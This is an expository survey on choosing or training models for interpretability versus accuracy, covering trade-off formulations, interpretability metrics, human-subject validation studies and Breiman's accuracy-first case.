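# Selecting or training models for interpretability rather than predictive accuracy alone

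## What it means to choose or train a model for interpretability

Machine-learning practitioners usually choose a model by how well it predicts. Selecting or training for interpretability also considers how well a specified kind of user can understand the way the model reaches its outputs. Statisticians were debating how to balance the two before 2001, mostly for small equations and decision trees. The debate now includes image classifiers and large language models.

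### Models, losses and held-out accuracy

A model is a function that takes an input, such as a medical scan, and returns an output, such as "disease" or "no disease". Its behaviour depends on adjustable parts, which in a neural network are numerical weights, often millions of them. In a decision tree, they are the questions in a flow chart. Each branching point tests one condition, such as whether the patient is over 65, and each end point, or leaf, gives a prediction.

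Training is a search for settings of those parts that make the training loss as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on examples with known answers. For a yes-or-no question, it can be the share of wrong answers. A program called the optimiser runs the search, and a property affects where the search ends only if it appears in the loss or in the limits on the search.

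A low training loss does not by itself show that a model will predict well on new data. *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, gives the extreme case of a model that repeats the labels it has already seen, which gets a perfect score but predicts nothing useful about new data. Practitioners therefore keep some examples out of training and count how often the finished model gets them right. This held-out accuracy estimates how often the model will classify fresh examples correctly. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) defines the corresponding error as the probability that the model misclassifies a fresh example. This definition assumes that the fresh example comes from the same source as the training data, which is often untrue in practice.

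### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

One problem with choosing a model by accuracy alone is that several models can be nearly tied. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of model on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 features per borrower. Test accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to 73.8% for a two-layer additive model that people can read. Each model's score varied by about two points between test splits, so most of the ranking is noise. A single decision tree with 7 leaves reached about 72%.

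The tied models used the data differently. Scrambling the feature ExternalRiskEstimate raised the loss of the boosted trees (many small trees added together) by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%. Scrambling the feature for revolving debt raised the loss of logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, by 23% and left the additive model's unchanged. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film that shows four versions of one murder. Rudin (2025) acknowledges in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the effect may be weaker when the input determines the answer, as when a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't. The input does not determine loan default in this way, nor most medical or criminal-justice outcomes.

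Accuracy also captures only part of what people want. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between test-set performance and the consequences of real deployment. He describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the data, fewer of these patients died, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those patients would share the pattern, but a doctor who could read the model might well have noticed it.

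Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need interpretability when they cannot write down everything they want from a system, such as every unsafe situation or a full definition of fairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for it when mistakes have no serious consequences or long use has already validated the system, as with ad servers and postal-code sorting.

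### Selection, training and post-hoc explanation

Selection works on finished models. A practitioner trains several in the ordinary way and lets interpretability decide among them. scikit-learn's *Balance model complexity and cross-validated score* does this for a program that classifies images of handwritten digits after compressing each one into a handful of summary variables. The most accurate setting uses 55 variables and scores 97.2%. The selection rule takes the fewest variables whose score stays close to that, and ends up with 25 variables and 96.4%. (The number of variables is a crude stand-in for interpretability, but the procedure is the same for any measure.)

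Training for interpretability changes the optimiser's objective or the set of models it can consider. This matters because selection can only choose among the models that training has produced. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) show two trees for Monk 2, a small benchmark dataset. CART, the classic tree-growing method from 1984, picks one split at a time and never revises a bad one. It produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69.4% test accuracy. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that optimises the whole tree for the best balance of accuracy and leaf count, produced one with 9 leaves and 73.2% test accuracy. Anyone selecting among CART trees could easily have concluded that no small, accurate tree existed for the problem.

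In post-hoc explanation, the practitioner trains and selects a model for accuracy alone, then runs a separate method to explain it, such as one that highlights the pixels with the most influence on an image classifier's output. Lipton notes that this approach gives up no predictive performance, but warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish intrinsic from post-hoc methods by causal necessity. In an intrinsic method, the interpretable components are part of the computation, so altering one directly alters the output, whereas erasing part of a post-hoc heat map has no effect on the model.

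Fazelpour (2024) points out in *Disciplining Deliberation* that demanding a certain kind of explanation can indirectly restrict the choice of model. A hospital that insists on reliable confidence intervals may end up using logistic regression, because the theory behind such intervals is firmer for logistic regression than for deep networks.

### Penalty, constraint and tolerance

Write L(f) for the loss of a model f, and K(f) for an interpretability measure on which lower is better, such as the number of leaves. Whether leaf counts track human understanding is a separate and difficult matter. Given some K, there are three general ways to put it to work:

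- Penalty: minimise L(f) + λ·K(f), where λ (lambda) sets the price of each unit of K.
- Constraint: minimise L(f) subject to K(f) ≤ k, where k is a fixed limit.
- Tolerance: minimise K(f) subject to L(f) ≤ L* + ε, where L* is the lowest loss any candidate achieves and ε is the extra loss the user will accept.

The general formula of Rudin and colleagues combines a penalty with a constraint. They also count the choice of model form as a constraint, because allowing only decision trees already limits the search. Ordinary software includes the penalty. For example, scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning* describes a setting, ccp_alpha, that serves as λ, with larger values pruning more of the tree. The digits example above uses the tolerance form.

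All three apply to both selection and training. In selection, L is normally the held-out error of finished models, and in training, it is the loss on the training examples.

Suppose a practitioner has three trees for the same task, and measures their held-out error.

| Tree | Error | Leaves | Error + 0.001 per leaf | Error + 0.01 per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 60 | 0.140 | 0.680 |
| B | 9% | 10 | 0.100 | 0.190 |
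| C | 12% | 4 | 0.124 | 0.160 |

A practitioner who considers only accuracy picks A. If they accept a model within two percentage points of the best accuracy, they can choose between A and B, and they pick B because it has fewer leaves. They also pick B if they apply a penalty of 0.001 per leaf, but they pick C if the penalty is 0.01 per leaf.

Trees A, B and C are all reasonable choices because each is on the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other model is at least as good on both accuracy and interpretability and better on one. A fourth tree with 10% error and 20 leaves would be off the front because B has lower error and fewer leaves, so nobody who cares only about error and leaf count should choose it. The front rules out trees like the fourth but doesn't determine which of A, B and C to choose.

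That choice depends on λ. A and B tie when 0.08 + 60λ = 0.09 + 10λ, which gives λ = 0.0002, and B and C tie at λ = 0.005. B wins anywhere between those values, a 25-fold range, which helps a practitioner who has only a rough idea of the right λ. Setting λ = 0.01 means accepting up to ten more mistakes per thousand cases to remove one leaf. If the cases are patients, choosing λ requires a judgement, which the data cannot provide, about how much harm from errors is worth accepting for a tree that doctors can check.

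Rudin and colleagues say that the trade-off constant, λ, can come from cross-validation (repeated held-out testing) or from the user's own preference. These methods serve different purposes. Cross-validation on accuracy finds the λ whose model predicts best, which here is small enough to return A. Under this method, the penalty serves only to limit overfitting, and understanding the model carries no weight for its own sake.

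The other two forms require the same judgement, since somebody has to choose k or ε. With a tolerance of half a point the practitioner keeps A, and with four points chooses C. The digits example shows how easily such a choice can go unnoticed. Its text describes the "one-standard-error" rule, but its code subtracts one standard deviation across 30 random splits, which is more than five times the usual standard error. With the standard error, the same procedure would have kept 45 variables instead of 25.

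A penalty can also fail to select reasonable compromises that a constraint or a tolerance would allow. For example, if a tree with 11% error and 9 leaves is added to the original three, it is on the Pareto front, and a limit of 9 leaves selects it. No value of λ selects it, because it beats C only when λ is below 0.002 and beats B only when λ is above 0.02.

In Fazelpour's set-theoretic account, accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no model is both accurate enough and interpretable enough. None of the three trees meets both a two-point accuracy tolerance and a five-leaf limit, so one of these requirements must be relaxed. Fazelpour argues that even then, a less accurate model need not lead to worse decisions, because the decisions depend on how people use the model. Dziugaite and colleagues add that an interpretability constraint can never improve the best error attainable in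 principle, but with limited data it can reduce overfitting, so the trained model may predict better.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Interpretability depends as much on the reader as on the tree, and leaf counts describe only the tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and they expect the requirements to vary with the task, the time available and the user's expertise. Someone making a decision at a bedside needs to understand the model quickly, while a scientist may have days. A clinician may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts she already knows, and a hospital ethicist may care only whether the decisions are ethical.

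The ranking of the three trees can therefore change with the user. A nurse who has to apply the rule from memory may not be able to use a tree bigger than C. An auditor with a week to look for discrimination can read all 60 leaves of A, so a coarser tree may be no better for the audit.

Lipton goes further and denies that interpretability is a single concept. It can mean that a person can work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and a sufficiently deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He concludes that any claim about interpretability should first define the term. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*,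 frame the optimisation problem as minimising prediction error subject to the model being interpretable for a target entity h, which might be an expert, a group of people or another AI system. In the notation above, K therefore depends on h, but most published values of K don't specify it.

### Five positions

Researchers who agree on all of this still disagree about what to do. Their views fall roughly into five positions:

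- Train for accuracy and explain the model afterwards, on the view, which Breiman held, that the most accurate predictors are generally complex.
- Choose the simplest of the equally accurate models, as Rudin recommends for noisy data, where she expects such a model usually to exist.
- Add explanation quality to the training loss, so that a neural network learns to produce usable explanations along with its predictions, an approach that Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, document in many variants.
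- Make every prediction pass through a layer of concepts that people can name, so that a user can see which concepts the model detected and correct them.
- Make a network's internal connections sparse, in some cases while pretraining a language model, so that the part that performs a given task is small enough to trace.

Defenders of these approaches disagree about how much accuracy interpretability sacrifices and how much computing and labour it requires. They also disagree about whether a measure such as leaf count still tracks how well people understand a model once the model has been optimised to reduce that measure.

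## How interpretability is measured, and whether the measures match human understanding

When practitioners select or train a model for interpretability, they represent interpretability with a number, K, such as a leaf count. The candidates for K fall into four families: the size of the model, the quality of its explanations, the meaningfulness of its parts, and the performance of people who use it. A program can compute the first three without human participants, but the fourth is needed to test whether they track human understanding.

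### The four families

Size measures count parts of the finished model. For a decision tree, this is usually the number of leaves. For a linear model, it is the number of nonzero coefficients, which are the weights on the features that affect the output. For a set of if-then rules, it is the number of rules or the length of each one. For neural networks, researchers use measures such as the average path length through a small tree that mimics the network, or the number of connections in a circuit (the part of a network that is sufficient to perform one task).

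Counts of model parts, such as coefficients or leaves, are hard to compare across different kinds of model. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that people understand linear models and trees in different ways. In a linear model, raising an input by one unit changes the output by the same amount everywhere, so a reader who knows the coefficients knows how the whole function behaves. A tree divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives one answer per box, so the reader has to find the right box. Ten coefficients in a linear model are therefore not equivalent to ten leaves in a tree. Counts are more meaningful within one kind of model, since Räz holds that models generally become harder to understand as they use more inputs.

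Measures of explanation quality compare an explanation with the model it describes. Fidelity measures how often a simple approximation gives the same output as the model, usually for inputs close to a particular case. If a three-feature formula matches a neural network's loan decision on 94 of 100 slightly altered copies of an application, its local fidelity is 94%. Stability measures how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation is unstable if it is based on income for one applicant and postcode for a nearly identical one.

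Two further measures come from deleting features. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a film review is positive, and an explanation highlights ten words as the reason. Deleting those ten words lowers the probability to 0.30. This drop of 0.60 is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and a large drop is good because it means the explanation left out little that mattered. Keeping only the ten words gives a probability of 0.85. This drop of 0.05 from the original is called sufficiency, and here a small drop is good. Both measures are somewhat noisy because a review with words missing is an unusual input, which may itself affect the model's output.

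All four measures concern faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. They don't show whether people can understand the explanation. For example, a printout of every weight in a network is perfectly faithful but useless to nearly everyone.

Measures of meaningfulness score how well a part of the model corresponds to something people recognise. In an image classifier, researchers can compute how much the region of a picture where a unit is active overlaps with the region that people have labelled "dog". To score a neuron in a language model, researchers can have a second language model describe the text that activates the neuron. A program then predicts the neuron's activity on new text from the description alone, and the score is how closely the prediction matches the real activity. For models that sort documents by subject, the usual measure is topic coherence,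 which has the longest record of checks against human judgement.

In a human test, people use the model for a task, and researchers record how well or how fast they do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what change to the input would change the output. In other versions, people choose the better of two explanations or look for the model's mistakes.

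### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use. Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the model's help. It is the most direct test and the most expensive, because experts' time is scarce. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do the same task with explanations written by another person.

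Human-grounded evaluation uses people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit many lay participants. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal quantity, such as a leaf count or a fidelity score. It suits measures that human experiments have already validated, but Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

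Training for interpretability almost has to depend on the third level, because an optimiser may evaluate the loss many thousands of times and nobody can run a user study at each step. It therefore matters whether somebody has checked the formal quantity against people beforehand, and on which task.

### Topic models and the intrusion tests

A topic model represents each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of words with probabilities. A user decides what a topic is about from its most probable words, such as "play, film, movie, theater". For years researchers compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the words of documents not used to train it, and assumed that the topics were meaningful.

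*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption with two tasks. In word intrusion, a worker sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth is an intruder that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so workers can't identify it just by picking a rare word. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess. The score is the share of workers who find the intruder. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic.

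Topic intrusion tests whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. The worker reads a document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the topics the model weights most heavily in that document, and the fourth, the intruder, has little weight. The worker picks the one that does not belong. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's weight to the weight of the topic the worker picked. A correct pick scores 0. If the intruder has a weight of 0.01 and the worker picks a topic with a weight of 0.20, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0.

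Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, completed each task. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, had the best held-out likelihood in three of the six settings, more than either of the other models. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its log likelihood averaged −7.387 per word, against −7.427 for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model since 2003, which makes each unseen word about 4% more probable on average. Yet the correlated model generally did worst on both human tests. Across the fitted models, workers tended to find fewer intruders when the likelihood was higher.

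The experiment shows that held-out likelihood cannot replace a human test. A researcher who chose by likelihood would have picked the correlated model in half of the settings, although people generally found its topics the least coherent. The experiment does not establish a general trade-off between prediction and meaning, because it rests on nine fitted models per collection. In the topic-intrusion test, the negative relationship came from the correlated model, while scores for the other two hardly changed with the number of topics. Chang and colleagues also point out that the correlated model may have faced a harder word test, because its intruders could come from a closely related topic.

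### Coherence as a substitute for people

Chang and colleagues suggested building a computational stand-in for human judgement, and researchers settled on normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] ÷ −log P(a, b)

The probabilities come from counting words in a reference collection, usually within a sliding window of about ten words. Suppose two words each appear in 2% of windows and appear together in 1%. By chance they would share 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of windows, so they occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance. Dividing log(25), which is 3.22, by −log(0.01), which is 4.61, gives an NPMI of about 0.70. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for words that occur independently and 1 for words that never occur apart. A topic's score combines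 the values for every pair among its top words.

If both words were ten times rarer, each would appear in 0.2% of windows and the two would appear together in 0.1%. Each would still accompany the other half of the time, but the NPMI would rise to 0.80. The formula therefore gives higher scores to rarer words that co-occur at the same rate.

Researchers came to accept NPMI because Lau and colleagues (2014) found that it correlated with human scores. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) questioned whether this still held for newer, neural topic models. They surveyed forty papers that claimed better coherence for such models and found that none had asked people to evaluate it. Roughly three in four did not state which reference collection they had used, although the score depends on it.

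They then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic. One of the neural models, Dirichlet-VAE, clearly scored best by NPMI, but the human results depended on the task. Dirichlet-VAE did better on word intrusion, and LDA did better when people rated topics on a three-point scale. With the larger reference collections, NPMI did correlate with human scores, at between 0.27 and 0.48, but it was a poor guide to choosing a model. In resampling tests, between 31% and 48% of the differences that were significant by NPMI corresponded to no meaningful difference in human scores. For the best alternative metric, the figure was still about a fifth.

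Rare words explain part of the gap. Workers said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and only 70% for Dirichlet-VAE. One Dirichlet-VAE topic consisted of stock-report abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". It had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average human rating of 1.6 out of 3. An LDA topic about city government ("city, mayor, state, officials") had an NPMI of only 0.09, but every worker found its intruder word.

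The human test can also underrate useful topics. Another LDA topic contained bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen and broker, and only 23% of workers found the intruder. The topic describes the newspaper's property listings quite well. Someone exploring the archive would probably want it, but a crowdworker who saw the words in isolation had no way to know what they had in common.

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper mismatch in a specialised field. The study fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy-of-science journals and recruited ten philosophy students as judges. Top2Vec, a method that clusters documents by similarity, had the highest automated coherence (0.72 to 0.80 on C_v, a relative of NPMI) but the lowest word-intrusion accuracy, 69%. BERTopic, another clustering method, had the second-lowest coherence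 and the highest accuracy, 90%. Top2Vec's intruders were probably easier to spot than average, because they were less similar to the topic words, so a harder test does not explain its poor result.

The same study also tested whether topics are distinct from one another. Students saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two, and Top2Vec ranked first. Users who want clearly separated topics and users who want each topic to make sense could therefore reasonably prefer different models. Researchers still use automated scores, however. *Similar but Not Redundant*, a November 2026 paper on fine-grained topic models, reports NPMI and two other coherence metrics because they remain widely used despite their known limits. It also uses a language model as a judge.

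### Language models as judges

A language model can take the intrusion test or rate a topic far more cheaply than a crowd of people can. *Similar but Not Redundant* cites a 2023 study by Stammbach and colleagues in which such ratings matched human judgement better than conventional metrics did. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) describe the correlations with human judgement in this line of work as mixed, with standard metrics doing better in some cases. They also object that a topic's top words are only part of what a topic model produces.

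Hoyle and Boyd-Graber's team based their protocol on how social scientists use topics. An annotator reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from one topic and writes a label for the category. The annotator then scores seven more documents for how well they fit the label and ranks them. A topic is good if these judgements agree with the topic model's document weights. The team collected annotations for 48 topics from three topic models trained on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills, then had language models follow the same steps.

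On individual documents, the stronger language models did about as well as a randomly chosen crowdworker, but ranking whole topics was harder. The table gives the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the human ranking of topics by how well their documents fitted.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Congressional bills |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, a language model | 0.48 | 0.22 |
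| One human, against the other humans | 0.41 | 0.09 |

NPMI provided no useful information about this task. The language model's correlations are modest, but so are a single person's, and the usual remedy is to average over several people. Hoyle and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their proxy replaces only one annotator, whereas disagreement among several annotators is a strong sign of a bad topic.

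*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) instead gives a language model one document and the topics that two topic models assigned to it, and asks which topics describe the document better. A statistical model then ranks the topic models from their wins and losses, much as chess ratings rank players.

More recent language models still do not reliably match human judgments. Karakkaparambil James (2026), in *When Lexical Change Misleads*, had GPT-5.5 judge whether a topic kept its meaning as its vocabulary changed over the years, as when "desktop" and "software" give way to "smartphone" and "app". Three people judged the same 120 topics. For one topic model, the correlation between GPT-5.5 and the people was 0.50 to 0.72, depending on the document collection. For another, it was 0.45 on newspaper articles and slightly negative on two collections of scientific papers. Each correlation is based on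 only 20 topics, so some of the variation is due to chance. Even so, validating GPT-5.5 on the first topic model would not have justified trusting it on the second.

### Whether simple, visible models help people

When a model makes predictions about individual cases, the common assumption is that people do better if it uses few features and they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

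The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and that either showed its coefficients or was a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical on the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour there came from how the model looked. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

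People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were clearly better at guessing its predictions, a task called forward simulation. This is the result that advocates of simple, visible models expect. But these participants did not make better use of the model. They deviated from its predictions as much as participants with the eight-feature black box did, although on ordinary apartments most would have done better by copying the model.

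The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and did not account for the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than those with a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

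Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, and two later experiments support this explanation. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown its coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout nearly eliminated the gap between visible and black-box models. The evidence of harm comes largely from one invented apartment and from lay participants with little at stake, so it is too limited to show that visibility generally makes people worse at spotting errors. But the effect recurred with new participants, and it was contrary to what most designers would have predicted.

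It also complicates the case of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. A doctor might catch that rule when reading the model at leisure, but someone who consults it case by case also sees its prediction and has less attention to spare. A hospital can therefore learn little about case-by-case use from a measure validated for leisurely reading.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) used a different task, asking people to judge which of two models was more accurate from explanations of their predictions. The number of features in the explanation had no detectable effect (an estimate of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06). But the simplest kind of explanation, a linear formula, worked best, which agrees with Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Fewer features helped people predict a model's output, but there is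 no sign that they helped people judge its quality.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Measuring interpretability by size assumes that every unit counted is equally hard for people to process. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that can be read in any order. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked a given recommendation, or worked out whether changing one fact would alter the answer.

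The experiments varied length (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion), how often the same condition recurred, and the number of "cognitive chunks", newly defined concepts that combine several conditions. Psychologists have long held that chunks help memory. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are easier to remember as CIA, FBI, NSA. Lage and colleagues therefore expected that naming each concept would speed people up.

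| Change to the rules | Extra seconds per correct answer, clinical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts written out in place, not named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

Each new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Naming the concepts unexpectedly made people slower, perhaps because they had to look up each name elsewhere on the page. The effects of length are less certain than those of concepts, because they remained statistically significant after the study's correction for multiple tests in only one of the two versions. The published text and statistical table are inconsistent about which one.

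None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so any difficulty showed up as slower responses. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people they recruited. A less careful group might have made more mistakes.

A plain count of lines can therefore rank two rule sets in the wrong order, which matters when choosing K. Removing three lines by introducing one new concept lowers the count but, on these estimates, adds two or three seconds to each answer. A familiar term may add much less time than an invented one. Every concept in the alien task was new to the participants, whereas a doctor already knows what "immunosuppressed" means.

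### Whether larger vision models have more interpretable units

Human tests can also measure how interpretable the units inside a neural network are. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people pictures that strongly activate one unit of an image classifier and pictures that barely activate it, then asked them which of two new pictures would activate the unit more. The choice is easy if the unit responds to something recognisable, such as fur or wheels. Otherwise, people are right about half the time.

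The study gathered more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets gave more interpretable units, and none of the newer models had more interpretable units than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Accuracy on images had improved greatly over the same years, so, as with topic models, better prediction did not bring more recognisable parts. The test covers only single units shown through example pictures, so a network could still be understandable through groups of units.

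### What has been validated, and for which task

Interpretability measures have to be validated with people separately for each task, and most existing validations are narrow. There is evidence that the number of features in a linear model indicates how well people can predict its output when they can see the coefficients, but none that it indicates how well they catch the model's errors. The length of a rule set has some support as a predictor of reading time, and the number of unfamiliar concepts has more. NPMI has moderate support for judging a single topic's words and little for choosing between topic models. Strong language models can replace one crowdworker in sorting documents under a topic, but this has to be checked again for each new kind of topic model.

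These experiments did not vary leaf count, the most common K for decision trees. The nearest evidence comes from rule sets, because each path from the top of a tree to a leaf amounts to one rule. It suggests that people take longer with trees that have more leaves, but it doesn't show how much each added leaf affects understanding. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people sometimes found larger models more interpretable.

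Fidelity, stability, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are useful because they describe how an explanation relates to a model, which no user study could establish. But only an experiment with loan officers can show whether an explanation with 94% fidelity helps them more than one with 80%.

The participants in all these experiments were crowdworkers, other lay people or students, and they worked on simplified tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of evaluation human-grounded. It remains an assumption that the results apply to doctors, auditors or engineers doing their own jobs.

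## The case for training for accuracy and explaining the model afterwards

The first of the five positions starts from the idea that an inaccurate model is a poor source of information, however easy it is to read. Breiman (2001) argued this in *Statistical Modeling*, where he criticized how most statisticians worked. He estimated that 98% of them began by assuming a simple equation for how nature had produced their data, such as a weighted sum plus noise, and then interpreted its coefficients. Breiman, who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, instead judged a model by its predictions on data held back from training. He argued that if an equation predicts badly, its coefficients describe the equation and may have little to do with nature.

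### Single trees against forests

Breiman helped invent the CART method for growing decision trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His random forests combine the votes of 50 or 100 trees. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the training data and can use only a few randomly chosen features at each branching point. Breiman compared single trees with random forests on ten data sets.

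| Data set | Single tree, test error (%) | Forest, test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest was more accurate on every dataset, though the difference on the diabetes data was small. The shuttle figures amount to one mistake in 14,500 cases for the forest, compared with nine. Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow a vote among 100 trees. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, and advised readers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

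Breiman's conclusion is broader than the table supports. Rudin objects that he treated CART's results as the best that any tree could do, so some of the gap may come from the CART algorithm rather than from using a single tree.

### What the forest revealed about hepatitis

Breiman thought the dilemma disappears once people ask for accurate information instead of a simple model. His best example uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features per patient. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression lowered this to 17.4%, and its coefficients suggested that features 7 and 11 were important. But a logistic regression using only those two features had an error of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives.

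The forest's error was 12.3%. To find out which features it relied on, Breiman shuffled one feature at a time among the patients each tree had not trained on and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for features 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better, because the two are highly correlated. A logistic regression using only feature 12 had an error of 15.7%, lower than the logistic regression with all 19 features.

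So explaining a black box had led Breiman to a one-feature model that was simpler and more accurate than the model a statistician would normally have interpreted. The evidence is thin, since the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients, and he tested feature 12 on the same patients he had used to pick it. Still, the example shows how a complex model can help someone who wants a simple one.

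Two statisticians who commented on the paper objected. D. R. Cox pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10%. Such predictions, he said, require some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed. Brad Efron held that the purpose of science is to open black boxes. Breiman answered that physicists accept general relativity even though its equations are harder than Newton's, and try to extract usable information from them. The analogy seems weak to the extent that physicists can write down those equations and derive consequences from them, which nobody can do with 100 trees.

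### The exchange with Bruce Hoadley

A third commenter, Bruce Hoadley, worked at Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO. Its models were scorecards, which divide each characteristic of a borrower into ranges, assign points to each range and add up the borrower's points. A scorecard is a form of generalized additive model (GAM), which sums one curve per input feature. More elaborate products first sorted borrowers with a small decision tree, then applied a separate scorecard at each leaf. Clients insisted on understanding the scores, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them.

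Hoadley described an experiment with 36 available characteristics, while a typical scorecard used about 15. Models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well on the test data, so he kept the one with 27 and named it the Fat Scorecard. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. It also beat the usual thinner scorecard on the original test data and on samples from one, two and three years later.

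Hoadley derived what he jokingly called the "Ping-Pong theorem" from such contests. If his team showed Breiman its best result, Breiman could beat it with a random forest, and if Breiman then showed his, the team could beat that with another scorecard. Hoadley published no error rates and did not claim that the Fat Scorecard would do as well on every data set. The Fat Scorecard also has 162 separate weights, which makes it hard to describe as a model that a client can understand.

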